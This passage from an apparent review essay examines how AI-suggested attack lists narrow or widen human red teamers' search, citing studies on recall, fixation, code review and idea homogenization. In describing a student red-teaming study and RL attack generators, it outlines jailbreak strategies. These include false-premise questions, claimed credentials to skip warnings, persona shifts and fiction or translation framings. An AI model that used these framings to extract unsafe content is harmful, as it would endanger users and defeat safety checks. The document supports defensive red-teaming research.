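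Making people think harder about what is missing may backfire. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) reports four experiments with pruned fault trees. In one, people who had to produce many reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who produced only a few. They found the task difficult and took the difficulty as a sign that there was little left to find.

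This happened mainly to people who knew little about the subject. People who knew more relied on the reasons they recalled rather than on how hard recalling them felt. Asking beginners to add ten attacks to an AI-proposed list might therefore leave them more convinced that the list was nearly complete, while experienced testers could do the exercise safely. Knowledge also helped with the pruned trees, but even knowledgeable participants didn't fully correct for the missing branches.

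### Part-list cueing: when reminders make it harder to remember

Someone who suspects that a list has gaps still has to fill them, and the items on the list can make this harder. In the standard demonstration, which goes back to Slamecka's experiments of 1968, people study a list of words. Later, some of them receive a random selection of those words and try to recall the rest, while others try to recall the whole list unaided. Those who receive the selection usually recall fewer of the remaining words than the others do, even though one would expect it to jog their memory. Psychologists call this part-list cueing impairment.

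According to *Self-paced part-list cuing*, researchers initially dismissed the effect as a product of the procedure, but it has since appeared in many settings over five decades. Lehmer and Bäuml's (2018) review, *The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing*, reports that experimenters have found it in general knowledge as well as in memory for a list people have just studied. The general-knowledge finding is closer to red teaming. A tester who knows twenty kinds of attack and sees five of them on an AI-proposed list may think of fewer of the other fifteen than if they had seen none.

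Lehmer and Bäuml describe three explanations. In the blocking account, what people have just seen keeps coming to mind and gets in the way, which is also how Smith explains design fixation. In the inhibition account, people silently recall the words they see, and this weakens their memory of the others. In the strategy disruption account, people have their own order for going through the material, and the words they are shown disrupt it. For example, a tester might usually think through a chatbot from its inputs to its outputs, and lose their place when a list jumps from role-play to spreadsheets.

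These explanations imply different results when the experimenter takes the words away. Recall should recover if the words only disrupted the order in which people were remembering, but the harm should last if they weakened other memories. Bäuml and Aslan found that the impairment persisted when people had studied the list once, without special instructions. It disappeared when people had built strong connections between the studied words, by studying them repeatedly or in a set order. By analogy, an experienced tester with a well-organised stock of attacks might recover after closing the list, while a beginner who knows a few unconnected tricks might not, though no one has tested this with attackers.

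The effect can also reverse. In three sets of experiments, the same kind of cue that hurt recall under ordinary conditions improved it under others:

- Goernert and Larson told some people to forget a list after they had studied it, and later asked for it anyway. The cues helped these people and hurt those who had been trying to remember.
- Bäuml and Samenieh gave people a task between two lists. The cues hurt recall of the earlier list after a dull counting task, but helped after an exercise in imagination that changed people's frame of mind.
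- Bäuml and Schlichting varied the delay. The cues hurt after a few minutes and helped after 48 hours.

Lehmer and Bäuml think that cues always do both harm and good, because they interfere with other memories but also bring back the setting in which people learned the material. When that setting is still fresh, people gain nothing from the reminder, so the cues only interfere. After a long gap, the reminder can help more than the interference hurts. For people who had organised the material well, cues given after a gap made no difference while they were present, and helped only on a later test without them. *Part-set cuing effects in spatial memory* also treats both the harm and the help as well established.

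A red teamer who attacked a similar chatbot yesterday is like someone tested a few minutes after studying a list. They still remember their own attacks and may do better to write those down before seeing others. Someone who last did this work a year ago may need a few examples to help them remember the rest.

Something similar happens when people recall together. A group remembers more than any one member would alone, but less than the same number of people working separately, when their answers are pooled and duplicates removed. This shortfall is called collaborative inhibition, and in red teaming terms it is a loss of collective coverage. The leading explanation, strategy disruption, is that each person's contributions interrupt the others' way of searching their memories. Like part-list cueing, the shortfall disappears after a long delay. An AI that keeps offering probes while a tester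 is thinking could interrupt the tester in the same way.

All of these experiments concern things people already know. A list can't make a tester forget an attack they have never heard of, such as hiding instructions in a calendar invitation, and they learn something if the list includes it. The harm is to the part of a search that draws on the tester's own knowledge, so an expert has more to lose from a list than a beginner. The experiments also have a fixed set of right answers and, unlike red teaming, no feedback from a target.

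### Reviewing code that an AI has already reviewed

Code reviewers, like red teamers, look for real faults, and AI tools now often comment on the code before the reviewers start. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested how these comments affect reviewers. They wrote or adapted six small programs, including a stopwatch and a to-do list, in both Java and Python, and planted 48 faults in them. Some were logic errors, and others were duplicated code or documentation that didn't match the program. Twenty-nine developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience wrote 72 reviews.

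The researchers compared three ways of reviewing code, with 24 reviews done each way. In the first, developers received only the code. In the second, they also received a review by ChatGPT, then based on GPT-4, and could keep, change or delete its comments. In the third, they received a review that pointed out every planted fault. The researchers had written this review themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but they presented it as machine-generated to see how people would behave with a much better tool.

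| Result | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Review with every planted fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues already in the review supplied (average) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues the developer kept (average) | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted faults found (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Different lines covered by all 24 reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

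A single review covered about as many lines of code with ChatGPT's help as without it, but together the assisted reviews covered 23% fewer lines than the manual ones, because the assisted developers tended to comment where ChatGPT had. On the Java number-conversion program, for instance, three developers working without help raised eight issues in places that neither of the others had mentioned, while three who started from ChatGPT's review raised three such issues.

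Tufano and colleagues report no statistical test of the pooled line counts, and because one comment can cover many lines, a few broad comments could account for part of the gap. The counts also don't measure how many kinds of fault the reviewers found. Of the 371 lines in the assisted reviews, 181 appeared in no review from the other two groups, so ChatGPT's comments also led reviewers to places the others had not commented on.

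The developers added issues of their own to the lists they were given. Those who received ChatGPT's review kept about seven of its issues and added nearly five, while those who received the planted faults kept all four and added between five and six. The assisted developers did not finish significantly sooner than unassisted ones. They spent some of their time reading the supplied comments and checking them against the code, which left less for an independent search.

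Developers who had ChatGPT's help found five issues of their own, while developers working without help found 7.7. The assisted developers may have found fewer only because ChatGPT had already named issues that they would have found anyway. Perttula and Liikkanen raised the same possibility about design examples.

Developers without help found half of the planted faults, and ChatGPT's review contained 42% on average. If developers given the review had searched as well as usual and added its finds to their own, they would have ended with about 71%, assuming the two sets of finds were unrelated. They ended with 50%. If they did search as well as usual, they would have found nearly everything in ChatGPT's review without it. Some overlap is likely, because both would tend to find the obvious faults, but an overlap that large seems less likely. Tufano and colleagues conclude that the review biased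 the developers, who found hardly any planted faults beyond those it named.

The experiment was small, though. The estimated effect of ChatGPT's review on the odds of finding a planted fault was almost exactly zero, but the range of uncertainty runs from about halving the odds to doubling them. The result is therefore consistent with a moderate benefit or a moderate harm.

The extra issues found in the assisted reviews were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated the severity of each issue from 1 to 3. The planted faults averaged 2.2, the other issues that unaided developers found averaged 1.8, and the other issues that ChatGPT suggested averaged 1.6. One fault that ChatGPT missed was a hexadecimal conversion that used base 8 instead of base 16. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing developers the AI's review only after they have submitted their own.

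GPT-4's score is out of date, since current models find far more faults in code, but how people respond to a machine's comments may change less. Following a model's comments makes more sense as the model improves, because it leaves fewer faults for anyone else to find. The developers who received every planted fault lost nothing by accepting the whole list. With a better model, faults missing from the list would be rarer, and a person who has found nothing beyond the list in twenty reviews has little reason to look hard in the next one.

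A newer experiment shows that a label alone can direct a reviewer's attention. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. Certain passages were labelled as written by an AI, although people had written all of the code. The researchers varied which participants saw a label on each passage, so they could compare the same code with and without one. Participants looked longer at a passage when it was labelled, by up to 60% for more complex code. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used as a sign of how thoroughly people read, didn't change. Twenty of the 32 said they had judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria.

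The labels in this experiment showed where the code came from, whereas an AI-proposed list points to suspected faults. Such a direct suggestion might draw attention at least as strongly. But Khojah and colleagues did not measure whether participants found the faults in the code, so spending extra time on labelled passages may not have led them to miss faults elsewhere.

### Computer marks on medical images

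Radiologists use computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks places on an X-ray or scan where there may be a tumour. In 2012 Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe published an eye-tracking study of how such marks affect a search. The 47 participants, who were not radiologists, looked for a target hidden in visual noise. For some of them, a simulated CAD system marked 75% of the targets, along with a few things that weren't targets.

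When the marks showed where a target might be, participants did better overall but missed unmarked targets more often than people who searched without marks. In red-teaming terms, the list increased total finds but reduced off-list finds. In a second experiment, the marks were meant to help people decide what an object was instead of where to look. These marks did not improve performance, and they did not significantly harm detection of unmarked targets. In both experiments, people with marks looked at less of the image.

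This is stronger evidence than the code reviews, because the experimenters knew where every target was and could count the unmarked ones separately. It's also further from red teaming, because a person can in principle look at all of an image but can't read every prompt that a chatbot might receive.

Half of the images in the early work contained a target, a far higher share than radiologists see in screening. Drew, Guthrie and Reback made targets rare in a 2020 study, *Worse in Real Life*, and the marks did more harm. An interactive version of the software didn't cause this harm. Serious failures in a well-tested chatbot are also rare, so the result suggests that lists might do most harm late in development, after earlier testers have found the common problems.

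CAD also disappointed in clinics. In 2015 Lehman and colleagues compared several hundred thousand American mammograms that radiologists had read with or without CAD, and found that it brought no improvement in accuracy. Those programs were much weaker than the AI that now reads mammograms, and their many false alarms may have done as much harm as the tumours they missed. Their record is a poor guide to screening today, but it does show that a tool can find real tumours by itself and still add little when a person uses it.

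### Threat catalogues and people who are not experts

Security specialists also write threat catalogues, which describe known dangers to a type of system, often with matching safeguards, so that people with little training can assess its risks. In 2015 de Gramatica and colleagues tested such catalogues with air traffic management professionals. Participants who were not security experts used either a general catalogue or one written for their field, while security experts applied the same assessment method without a catalogue. The threats and safeguards the non-experts identified were as good as those the experts identified.

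This result counts against the concern that lists narrow a search. Without a catalogue, a beginner may think of only three or four threats remembered from the news, so a list has few ideas to suppress. Part-list cueing also has less recall to disrupt when someone knows few attacks. An AI-proposed list could help a domain expert in the same way, such as a nurse who tests a medical chatbot and knows which wrong answers would hurt a patient but has never heard of a jailbreak.

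The study compared different people as well as different ways of working, so it can't show how much the catalogue contributed. It also assessed the quality of the threats, but a group whose members all draw good threats from the same catalogue may still cover few kinds of threat.

De Gramatica and colleagues also asked participants about catalogues. Non-experts worried most about finding their way around a long and general one. Experts valued a catalogue for its common vocabulary and as a check that they had forgotten nothing. A catalogue can't fully provide that check, because it includes only the threats its writers remembered. The mechanics in the car experiment had years of experience and a branch reserved for whatever the tree left out, but they still gave that branch less than half of its proper share.

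## One source, many people: how AI suggestions make ideas alike

Homogenization occurs when different people's ideas become more alike because they drew on the same source. It affects a group, whereas design fixation and part-list cueing narrow one person's search.

Getting stuck on an example and having the same ideas as other testers are separate problems, and a group can have either one alone. Ten testers who each get stuck on a different example may still try a wide range of attacks between them. But if ten flexible testers skim the same AI-proposed list and each choose the few attacks that look most promising, they will probably choose many of the same ones.

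A shared list of suggestions can reduce the number of kinds of attack a team tries. If n testers choose independently, and each has a probability p of trying a certain kind of attack, the chance that at least one of them tries it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The sum of these chances over all kinds of attack is the group's expected coverage. Suppose there are 20 kinds and each tester tries four on average. If every kind is equally popular (p = 0.2), ten testers cover about 18 kinds. If a shared list makes four kinds very popular (p = 0.7) and leaves the other 16 with p = 0.075 each, testers still try four kinds on average, but ten of them cover only about 13. Fifty testers would cover nearly all 20 in either case, so homogenization reduces coverage more in small teams than in large ones.

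### Better stories that resemble each other

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone. Another could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. About 88% of the people who could ask GPT-4 for ideas did so. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning which writers had used AI.

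Readers rated stories as 5.4% more novel when writers could get one AI idea, and 8.1% more novel when they could get five. Ratings of usefulness (suitability for the audience and for publication) rose by 3.7% and 9.0%. Most of the benefit went to writers who had scored low on a creativity test. When these writers could get five ideas, readers rated their stories about as highly as those of the most creative writers, who gained little from the ideas.

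Doshi and Hauser compared the stories using embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings usually end up close together. They measured how similar each story was to the average of the others in its group. On a scale of 0 to 100, similarity was 0.87 points higher than among unaided stories when writers could get one AI idea, and 0.72 points higher when they could get five. These increases are small, but they equal about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of the unaided stories' scores. Stories by writers who could get AI ideas were also about 5% closer to GPT-4's ideas than unaided stories were.

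Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma. Each writer does better by asking AI for ideas, but readers get a narrower range of stories. A company that pays red teamers for each failure they find could create the same conflict. Unless the company refuses to pay for duplicates, a tester loses nothing when a colleague tries the same attacks.

*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* reports an experiment in which stories people wrote without AI combined 3.45 genres on average, while stories from the group that gave the AI the most creative work combined 4.07, as classified by GPT-4o. But across the AI-assisted groups, stories moved away from personal experience and toward popular genres such as fantasy, mystery and science fiction. Similarly, a tester's log could contain more kinds of attack while the whole team's logs moved toward the best-known ones.

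### Nine people with the same toy

One example of homogenization comes from experiments in which Lee and Chung asked people for gift ideas, toys made from household objects and new uses for old items. Each person gave one idea, some using ChatGPT (then based on GPT-3.5), and evaluators rated the ChatGPT users' ideas as more creative. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reran the analysis on the original data in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"* and obtained the same main results.

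In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) returned to these experiments and compared the ideas within each group. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. According to *New in Nature*, a summary from the researchers' own Mack Institute, 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users overlapped with someone else's. Nine people independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The ideas people had without ChatGPT were all different. Across five experiments, 37 of 45 statistical comparisons showed significantly less diversity with ChatGPT.

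These results are closer to collective coverage than the story results are, because the researchers checked whether people had the same concept. But each person gave only one idea, while red teamers usually make many attempts. People tend to start with the most common ideas, as Perttula and Liikkanen pointed out about design, so a first idea may overlap with other people's more than a fifth or a tenth would.

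Axios' *Study* (2025) reports that participants who searched the web instead of using ChatGPT produced the most unique concepts. Using an outside source therefore doesn't have to make people's ideas alike. Two people who search with different words and open different pages get different material, whereas ChatGPT users often received much the same suggestion.

### When people ask an image generator for help

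Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, tested whether AI can help people avoid copying an example they have already seen. They showed a chatbot avatar, a friendly robot, to 60 people with some visual design experience and gave them 20 minutes to sketch other avatars. A third had no further help, a third could use Google's image search, and a third could use the image generator Midjourney. Two raters counted how many of the robot's 14 main features reappeared in each sketch.

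The researchers' statistical model estimates that a typical sketch shared about 24% of the robot's features when people had no help, 33% when they used image search and 35% when they used Midjourney. The evidence that Midjourney increased copying is strong, but image search increased it almost as much. The evidence about the range of ideas is weaker. The model gives an 86% probability that Midjourney reduced how many types of sketch each person drew. Originality, measured by how few other people drew the same type, fell by only about three percentage points.

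Participants' own requests partly caused the problem. Of the 117 prompts they wrote for Midjourney, 44% contained a word from the written brief, and 57% asked for a robot or a chatbot. Midjourney then returned many robots, and 44% of its 468 images resembled the original example. A red teamer who pastes a company's safety policy into a chatbot and asks for attacks could likewise get ideas that follow its headings and miss harms the policy's writers never considered.

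Some participants moved away from the example robot but then fixated on Midjourney's images. One typed "goddess", received pictures of women's faces and drew three similar faces. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this "fixation displacement". An experimenter who measures only similarity to the first example would record it as an improvement. Likewise, a manager who counts attacks outside last year's list may think testers are exploring even if they have all moved to the same new list.

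### What the pooled estimates mean

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the results of 28 studies. It reports effects as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much scores vary within the groups), with a small correction for studies with few participants.

| Effect of working with AI | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval | Effect sizes pooled |
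|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity of ideas | 0.27 | 0.02 to 0.53 | 21 |
| Diversity of ideas | −0.86 | −1.33 to −0.40 | 6 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.27 means that the average person with AI scores higher than about 61% of people without it. A g of −0.86 means that the average result with AI is less diverse than about 80% of results without it. It doesn't mean that people lose 86% of their variety, and a manager can't use it to work out how many kinds of attack a red team would miss.

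The six diversity results come from four studies with 1,017 participants, and two of the six results are from Doshi and Hauser's experiment. Another of the studies evaluates short stories written by people and by language models. Holzner and colleagues include it when they compare people against AI, but not when they pool results on creativity from people working with AI. The diversity estimate may therefore partly reflect how similar the models' own stories are, rather than how people write with a model's help.

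Removing any one result doesn't overturn the estimate. Without the most extreme one, it shrinks to −0.66, and the confidence interval still excludes zero. But the results differ from each other far more than chance would explain. The confidence interval describes only the average effect, so the effect in a new setting could be quite different. By a rough calculation from the published figures, a new study would likely find anything from a loss of more than two standard deviations to a gain of more than half of one. The average points clearly toward less diversity, but not every team will necessarily lose variety.

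AI also raised creativity by 0.65 standard deviations among members of the general public, but by almost nothing among people from universities and business. If professional red teamers resemble the second group, AI suggestions could make their ideas less varied without improving each person's work. This is only a possibility, because none of these participants were looking for failures.

### An experiment in which AI ideas increased variety

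*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn et al., 2024) found the opposite effect on a group. Its 844 volunteers suggested 3,414 creative uses for a tyre, a shoe, a table, a bottle or a pair of trousers. Before each answer, they ranked a set of examples by creativity.

In the control condition, the examples were the six most recent ideas from earlier participants. Each new idea replaced the oldest one, and the researchers started a new chain after every 20 people. In the other conditions, ideas from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) made up a small or large part of the set, with or without an AI label. Participants wrote their own answers and didn't talk to ChatGPT.

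Ashkinaze and colleagues found that people's ideas were further apart, as measured by embeddings, when they saw many AI examples. The effect was 0.31 when the examples were labelled and 0.26 when they weren't, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every value in one group exceeds every value in the other. A few AI examples had an effect only when they were unlabelled, and it was much smaller (0.11). The ideas were no more creative in any condition.

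The order in which people answered helps explain this. In the control condition, ideas became more alike as the chain went on, because people picked up themes from those before them. This convergence disappeared when people saw many AI examples, which seem to have given them a fresh source of ideas.

For red teaming, the comparison shows that a list containing AI ideas can be better than a list containing only colleagues' ideas. It can't show whether either is better than no list, because everyone in the experiment saw examples. Each person also gave only one idea per object, so the experiment didn't measure how widely one person's ideas ranged.

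Evidence on fixation is also mixed. *Inkspire* (2025), a paper about an AI sketching tool, describes recent experiments on generative AI and fixation as contradictory. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues cite several studies by Davis and others in which an AI assistant called the Creative Sketching Partner appeared to help people overcome fixation. Its designers built the assistant to offer inspiration for sketches, whereas Midjourney produced whatever participants requested.

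### What separates the results

| Experiment | What people received | What the comparison group had | Individual ideas | Group's variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi and Hauser | Story ideas from GPT-4 on request | No ideas | Better | Lower |
| Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch | Help from ChatGPT | Their own ideas or a web search | Better | Lower |
| Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues | An example, then Midjourney | The example, with or without image search | More copying | Slightly lower |
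| Ashkinaze and colleagues | ChatGPT's ideas mixed with other people's | Only other people's ideas | No better | Higher |

Differences between models can't explain the whole disagreement, because GPT-3.5 supplied the ideas both for the toys that came out alike and for the household-object uses that came out more varied.

Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that how people use AI could matter. Their participants saw AI ideas but did not work with a model directly, whereas people in many earlier experiments did. This may be part of the explanation, but Doshi and Hauser's writers received only a three-sentence idea and their stories still became more alike. The writers had asked for that idea, though, and may have felt more committed to it than someone who sees it among several others.

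How much AI suggestions make ideas alike may also depend on the task. A story writer can borrow a plot, a setting and a tone from one suggestion, while a new use for a tyre is a single short idea. In red teaming, a tester might borrow only the idea of hiding instructions in a document, or might also copy the AI's choice of document, invented user and forbidden request.

The comparison group seems to be the best explanation. People who think alone start from different memories and experiences, so consulting the same model gives them a common source. People who read each other's ideas already have one, so a model can add something new. A red team that posts every successful attack in a shared channel resembles the control group in the chain experiment, and AI ideas may widen its search. Contractors who work separately are more like the unaided writers, and AI ideas are more likely to make their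 searches overlap.

None of these experiments compared giving everyone the same AI list with giving each person a separate one. But separate requests don't guarantee variety. Doshi and Hauser's writers each made their own requests, and the people who named the toy castle also worked independently. The variety of people's ideas therefore depends largely on how much a model's lists differ from each other. Ashkinaze and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Siangliulue and others in which the diversity of the ideas people saw affected the diversity of their own.

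### Why a model's lists resemble each other

*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) gives two reasons why models repeat themselves. The first applies across sessions. Each person knows a small and unusual part of what humanity knows. A birdwatcher asked for a fitness product might propose an app that plans hikes around bird migration, which few other people would think of. A model learns from millions of people's writing but combines it into a single set of probabilities. Developers then train it further on the combined preferences of many raters. Every new session draws on the same probabilities, so asking a model a hundred times tends to produce less varied ideas than asking a hundred people.

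The second reason is that, within a session, a model generates each word from the text so far, including its own earlier ideas. If the first fitness product it suggests tracks the user's progress, later ones tend to do so too. Deng and colleagues regard this as a form of fixation. A list of AI-proposed attacks could therefore contain several versions of one attack, and another tester's list could contain versions of the same attack.

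In experiments by Deng and colleagues, people and models each proposed ten fitness products, one at a time. Under ordinary instructions, the models' ideas were less diverse than people's, and raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, didn't close the gap. The main experiments used GPT-4o, but two newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, produced the same results, so the repetition isn't just a weakness of older models. However, combining assigned personas with step-by-step revision made the models' ideas more diverse than people's.

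Deng and colleagues also criticise the use of embeddings to measure diversity. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit scored only 0.37 for similarity because they used different words. A model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, partly because the model described both in the same style. Embeddings can therefore make models look more repetitive than they are. To avoid this, Deng and colleagues sorted ideas into categories by meaning, and still found that models' ideas were less diverse than people's.

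This criticism also affects the results for people who use AI. Doshi and Hauser's writers may have borrowed some of GPT-4's phrasing, which would make their stories look more alike. In the chain experiment, mixing human and AI phrasing could have made ideas look more different. For red teaming, counting kinds of attack would be safer than relying on distances between prompts.

*The Variance Paradox* (Ghafouri, 2025) argues that sameness can eventually help people combine ideas from different fields, because AI describes those ideas in a common form. For example, a fraud investigator and a software tester might combine attacks more easily if they receive them in the same format. Ghafouri does not test this theory with an experiment, and expects the benefit only when people actively select and rework what the AI gives them.

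There is also some evidence from outside the laboratory. Deng and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 41 million research papers, in which Hao and others found that the use of AI tools was associated with higher productivity for individual scientists and a narrower range of topics across science. Like red teamers, scientists gain more as a group when they don't all investigate the same thing.

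### Attack generators that learn to repeat themselves

Some AI-proposed attacks come from models trained specifically to attack, often through reinforcement learning. The model receives a reward when an attack works and becomes more likely to write similar ones. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) says that a model trained this way tends to repeat nearly the same successful attack, while a model given only instructions and a few examples writes more varied attacks that seldom work.

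Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this loss during training. In each of three runs, an attacking model with 14 billion parameters wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. A defending model answered, and a classifier judged which attacks had worked. After every two updates to the attacker, Tava trained the defender to refuse successful attacks. To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other requests, and compared the average distance between attacks on the same request with their average distance before training.

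| After 24 updates to the attacker | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety remaining | 63% | 61% | 63% |
| Variety remaining, comparing attacks of similar length | 71% | 68% | 72% |
| First attempts that succeeded before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First attempts that succeeded after training | 85% | 58% | 77% |

The attackers lost 37% to 39% of their variety while becoming much more successful. Part of the measured loss came from the attacks growing longer, because embeddings tend to place longer texts closer together. Among attacks of similar length, the loss was 28% to 32%. Tava stopped training after seeing that variety had fallen below the study's threshold in all three runs, so the results may look more certain than they are.

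Variety rose before it declined in the first two runs, by 41% after one update in the first and by 66% after two in the second. A modest amount of training might therefore give an attacker some success without making it repetitive, but the increases didn't appear in the third run.

The mix of successful attacks also changed. Attacks that presented a request as fiction or a thought experiment rose from 14% of successes early in training to 63% near the end. Attacks that asked for the harmful content in another form, such as a translation or a piece of code, fell from 53% to 16%. The final mix differed between runs. At the last update, fiction and thought experiments made up 79% of successes in the first run but 32% in the third, where three other kinds remained common. The attackers' prompts for a given request became more alike in every run, but they did not always converge on one kind of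 attack.

Tava supplied the harmful requests, so the study can't show whether a trained attacker would think of fewer harms. The study also had no human testers, and its results apply most directly to teams that get their ideas from a specially trained attacker. A manager who compares several versions of an attacker and keeps the one with the highest success rate may choose the most repetitive one. But when Beutel and colleagues also rewarded their attacker for differing from its past attempts, its attacks were considerably more varied and still worked.

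### Choosing from a varied list

Even a varied list helps only if testers use the unusual items. In *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, Chen and Jiao (2026) asked 50 people to choose their favourite from sets of eight posters. When the posters ranged from very plain to very busy, participants chose one of the two middle posters 56% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. When all eight posters were similar, they chose one of the same two only 34% of the time. Chen and Jiao conclude that a wider range of options pushes people toward the middle.

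That comparison is flawed because the similar sets contained two more posters from the middle of the range, and choices of those weren't counted. If people liked all four middle posters equally, they chose one of them about 68% of the time, more than in the varied sets. The experiment therefore shows that people often avoided the extremes in a varied set, but not that variety makes them choose more cautiously.

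Chen and Jiao made the posters by hand to control how much they differed, so participants weren't choosing among real AI suggestions. People may also prefer posters that are neither bare nor crowded. A red teamer has a different aim, and might pick a strange attack because the developers are less likely to have prepared for it. But a tester with a quota might prefer a familiar attack that seems likely to work. If most testers choose that way, adding unusual attacks to an AI-proposed list will barely increase the team's coverage, because hardly anyone will run them.

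## AI suggestions given to people who audit chat systems

Red teamers get a reply after every attempt, unlike people who invent toys or sketch robots. The worry about AI-proposed lists assumes that examples narrow the search even with this feedback. Park and colleagues ran the closest test of that assumption in February 2026, when 71 students attacked the team's shopping chatbot for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without.

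### What the students saw

The students came from a single course at an American university, and most had never done red teaming. The researchers showed them the interface, explained eight types of failure (such as unsafe advice, invented facts, bias and privacy breaches) and demonstrated one or two attacks. The students then tried to find as many failures as they could. They chose which products and failures to target, and wrote a report on each conversation. Thirty-five students began without AI and 36 began with it.

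In the assisted session, participants had a scenario generator that suggested three attack ideas at a time, a detector that labeled any failure it found in each finished conversation, and a report generator that drafted the write-up.

The scenario generator drew on a table of eleven named attack strategies. In one, the shopper states something false and asks a question that assumes it is true. For example, a parent says that melatonin gummies are completely safe, then asks how many to give a six-year-old. In another, the shopper treats a danger as routine, for instance by asking which propane heater would best warm a sealed garage. In a third, someone who claims to be a licensed chemist tells the chatbot to skip the warnings.

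The generator's instructions included an example of each relevant strategy and required its three suggestions to use different strategies. A student who sent all three unchanged would therefore get credit for three strategies without thinking of an attack.

### More success and a wider range

| Average per student | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 4.0% | 14.2% |
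| Probes sent | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Attack strategies tried | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Product categories tried | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Failure types targeted | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Different combinations of strategy, product and failure type | 3.2 | 4.1 |

Thirty students had a higher success rate with AI help, and six had a lower one. The other 35 did not succeed in either session. The increases in strategies, products and combinations were statistically significant. The increase in failure types narrowly missed significance, even before Park and colleagues corrected for testing several outcomes.

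So the students used more ways of attacking but looked for about the same range of failures. One reason may be that they all knew the eight failure types from the introduction. Even in the session without AI, they had a list of what to look for and had seen an example attack, so the experiment can't show how they would have searched without a list or an example.

Students sent 25% more probes with AI help and tried about 32% more strategies. Some of that extra breadth came from the additional probes, since a student with unchanged habits would usually try more strategies in four or five attempts than in three or four. In both sessions, more than nine in ten probes used a combination the student hadn't tried before, so each attempt was about as likely to be new with help as without it.

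Sending more probes in the same 12 minutes is still useful to a manager who pays by the hour. But the report generator, rather than the attack ideas, may have given students time for the extra probes. They submitted 150 of the generator's 160 drafts unchanged, and could spend the time saved on another attack.

### Coverage by the whole class and by a small team

The class as a whole tried all eleven strategies and targeted every failure type in both conditions. This is only weak evidence that AI help had no effect on collective coverage, because 71 people would probably try all eleven strategies with or without suggestions.

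The number of students who tried each strategy is more informative. Without AI help, only two students claimed professional credentials to get around a safety rule, and two tried to extract private information. With help, each strategy was tried by at least four students. The median number of students per strategy rose from 10 to 21.5.

Suppose a team is made up of five of these students, picked at random. If 10 of the 71 students tried a certain strategy, there is a 54% chance that at least one of the five did. If 21 or 22 tried it, the chance is about 85%. A small team of beginners would therefore probably cover more of the listed strategies with the generator than without it.

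This is good evidence against the simplest version of the homogenization worry, that a shared list sends everyone to the same few attacks. The generator chose among eleven strategies, partly based on the product and failure types each student had entered, so a fixed list of five attacks would not spread people out in the same way.

### Attacks that the table left out

The results provide much less evidence about failures outside the generator's list. To count strategies, Park and colleagues had a model sort every probe into one of the generator's eleven strategies or "other". The model would have to put an attack unlike any of the eleven under the nearest strategy or in "other", along with ordinary requests such as a gift for under $50. The sorting rules put attempts to make the chatbot ignore its instructions under one of two listed strategies, which involve wearing down a constraint or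 giving the chatbot a new persona.

If the suggestions led students to abandon a whole family of unusual attacks, the count of strategies might not change, because the table had no separate entry for those attacks. Detecting such a loss would require categories drawn up independently of the generator, which is one of the problems that better coverage measures have to solve.

Product categories partly meet this standard, because 35 of them came from eBay's departments rather than the table of strategies. Students covered more of these categories with AI help. However, the tool could also suggest products and was instructed to pick four with different risks, so students may have been following its suggestions.

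Broad categories can also hide similarity between students' attacks. If twenty students asked about heaters in sealed garages, each would count as having tried the strategy of treating a danger as routine, just as if each had asked about a different danger. The researchers did not compare the wording or subject of different students' probes. They leave open whether repeated use of such AI suggestions would make people's searches more alike.

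One of the four industry practitioners they interviewed afterwards raised this concern, saying that generated prompts can "converge upon averages". Practitioners suggested letting testers adjust how varied the suggestions are, for example by raising the model's temperature. However, Deng, Brucks and Toubia found that raising the temperature did not make a model's ideas as varied as people's.

The count of failure types is also limited because it records what a probe was looking for, whether or not it succeeded. A student who asked for another customer's address and was politely refused was still counted as having covered privacy. Park and colleagues do not report how many different kinds of failure the students found. Students made 51 successful probes with AI help and 11 without, so the assisted sessions could well have uncovered more kinds, if the successes were real.

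### Who decided that an attack had worked

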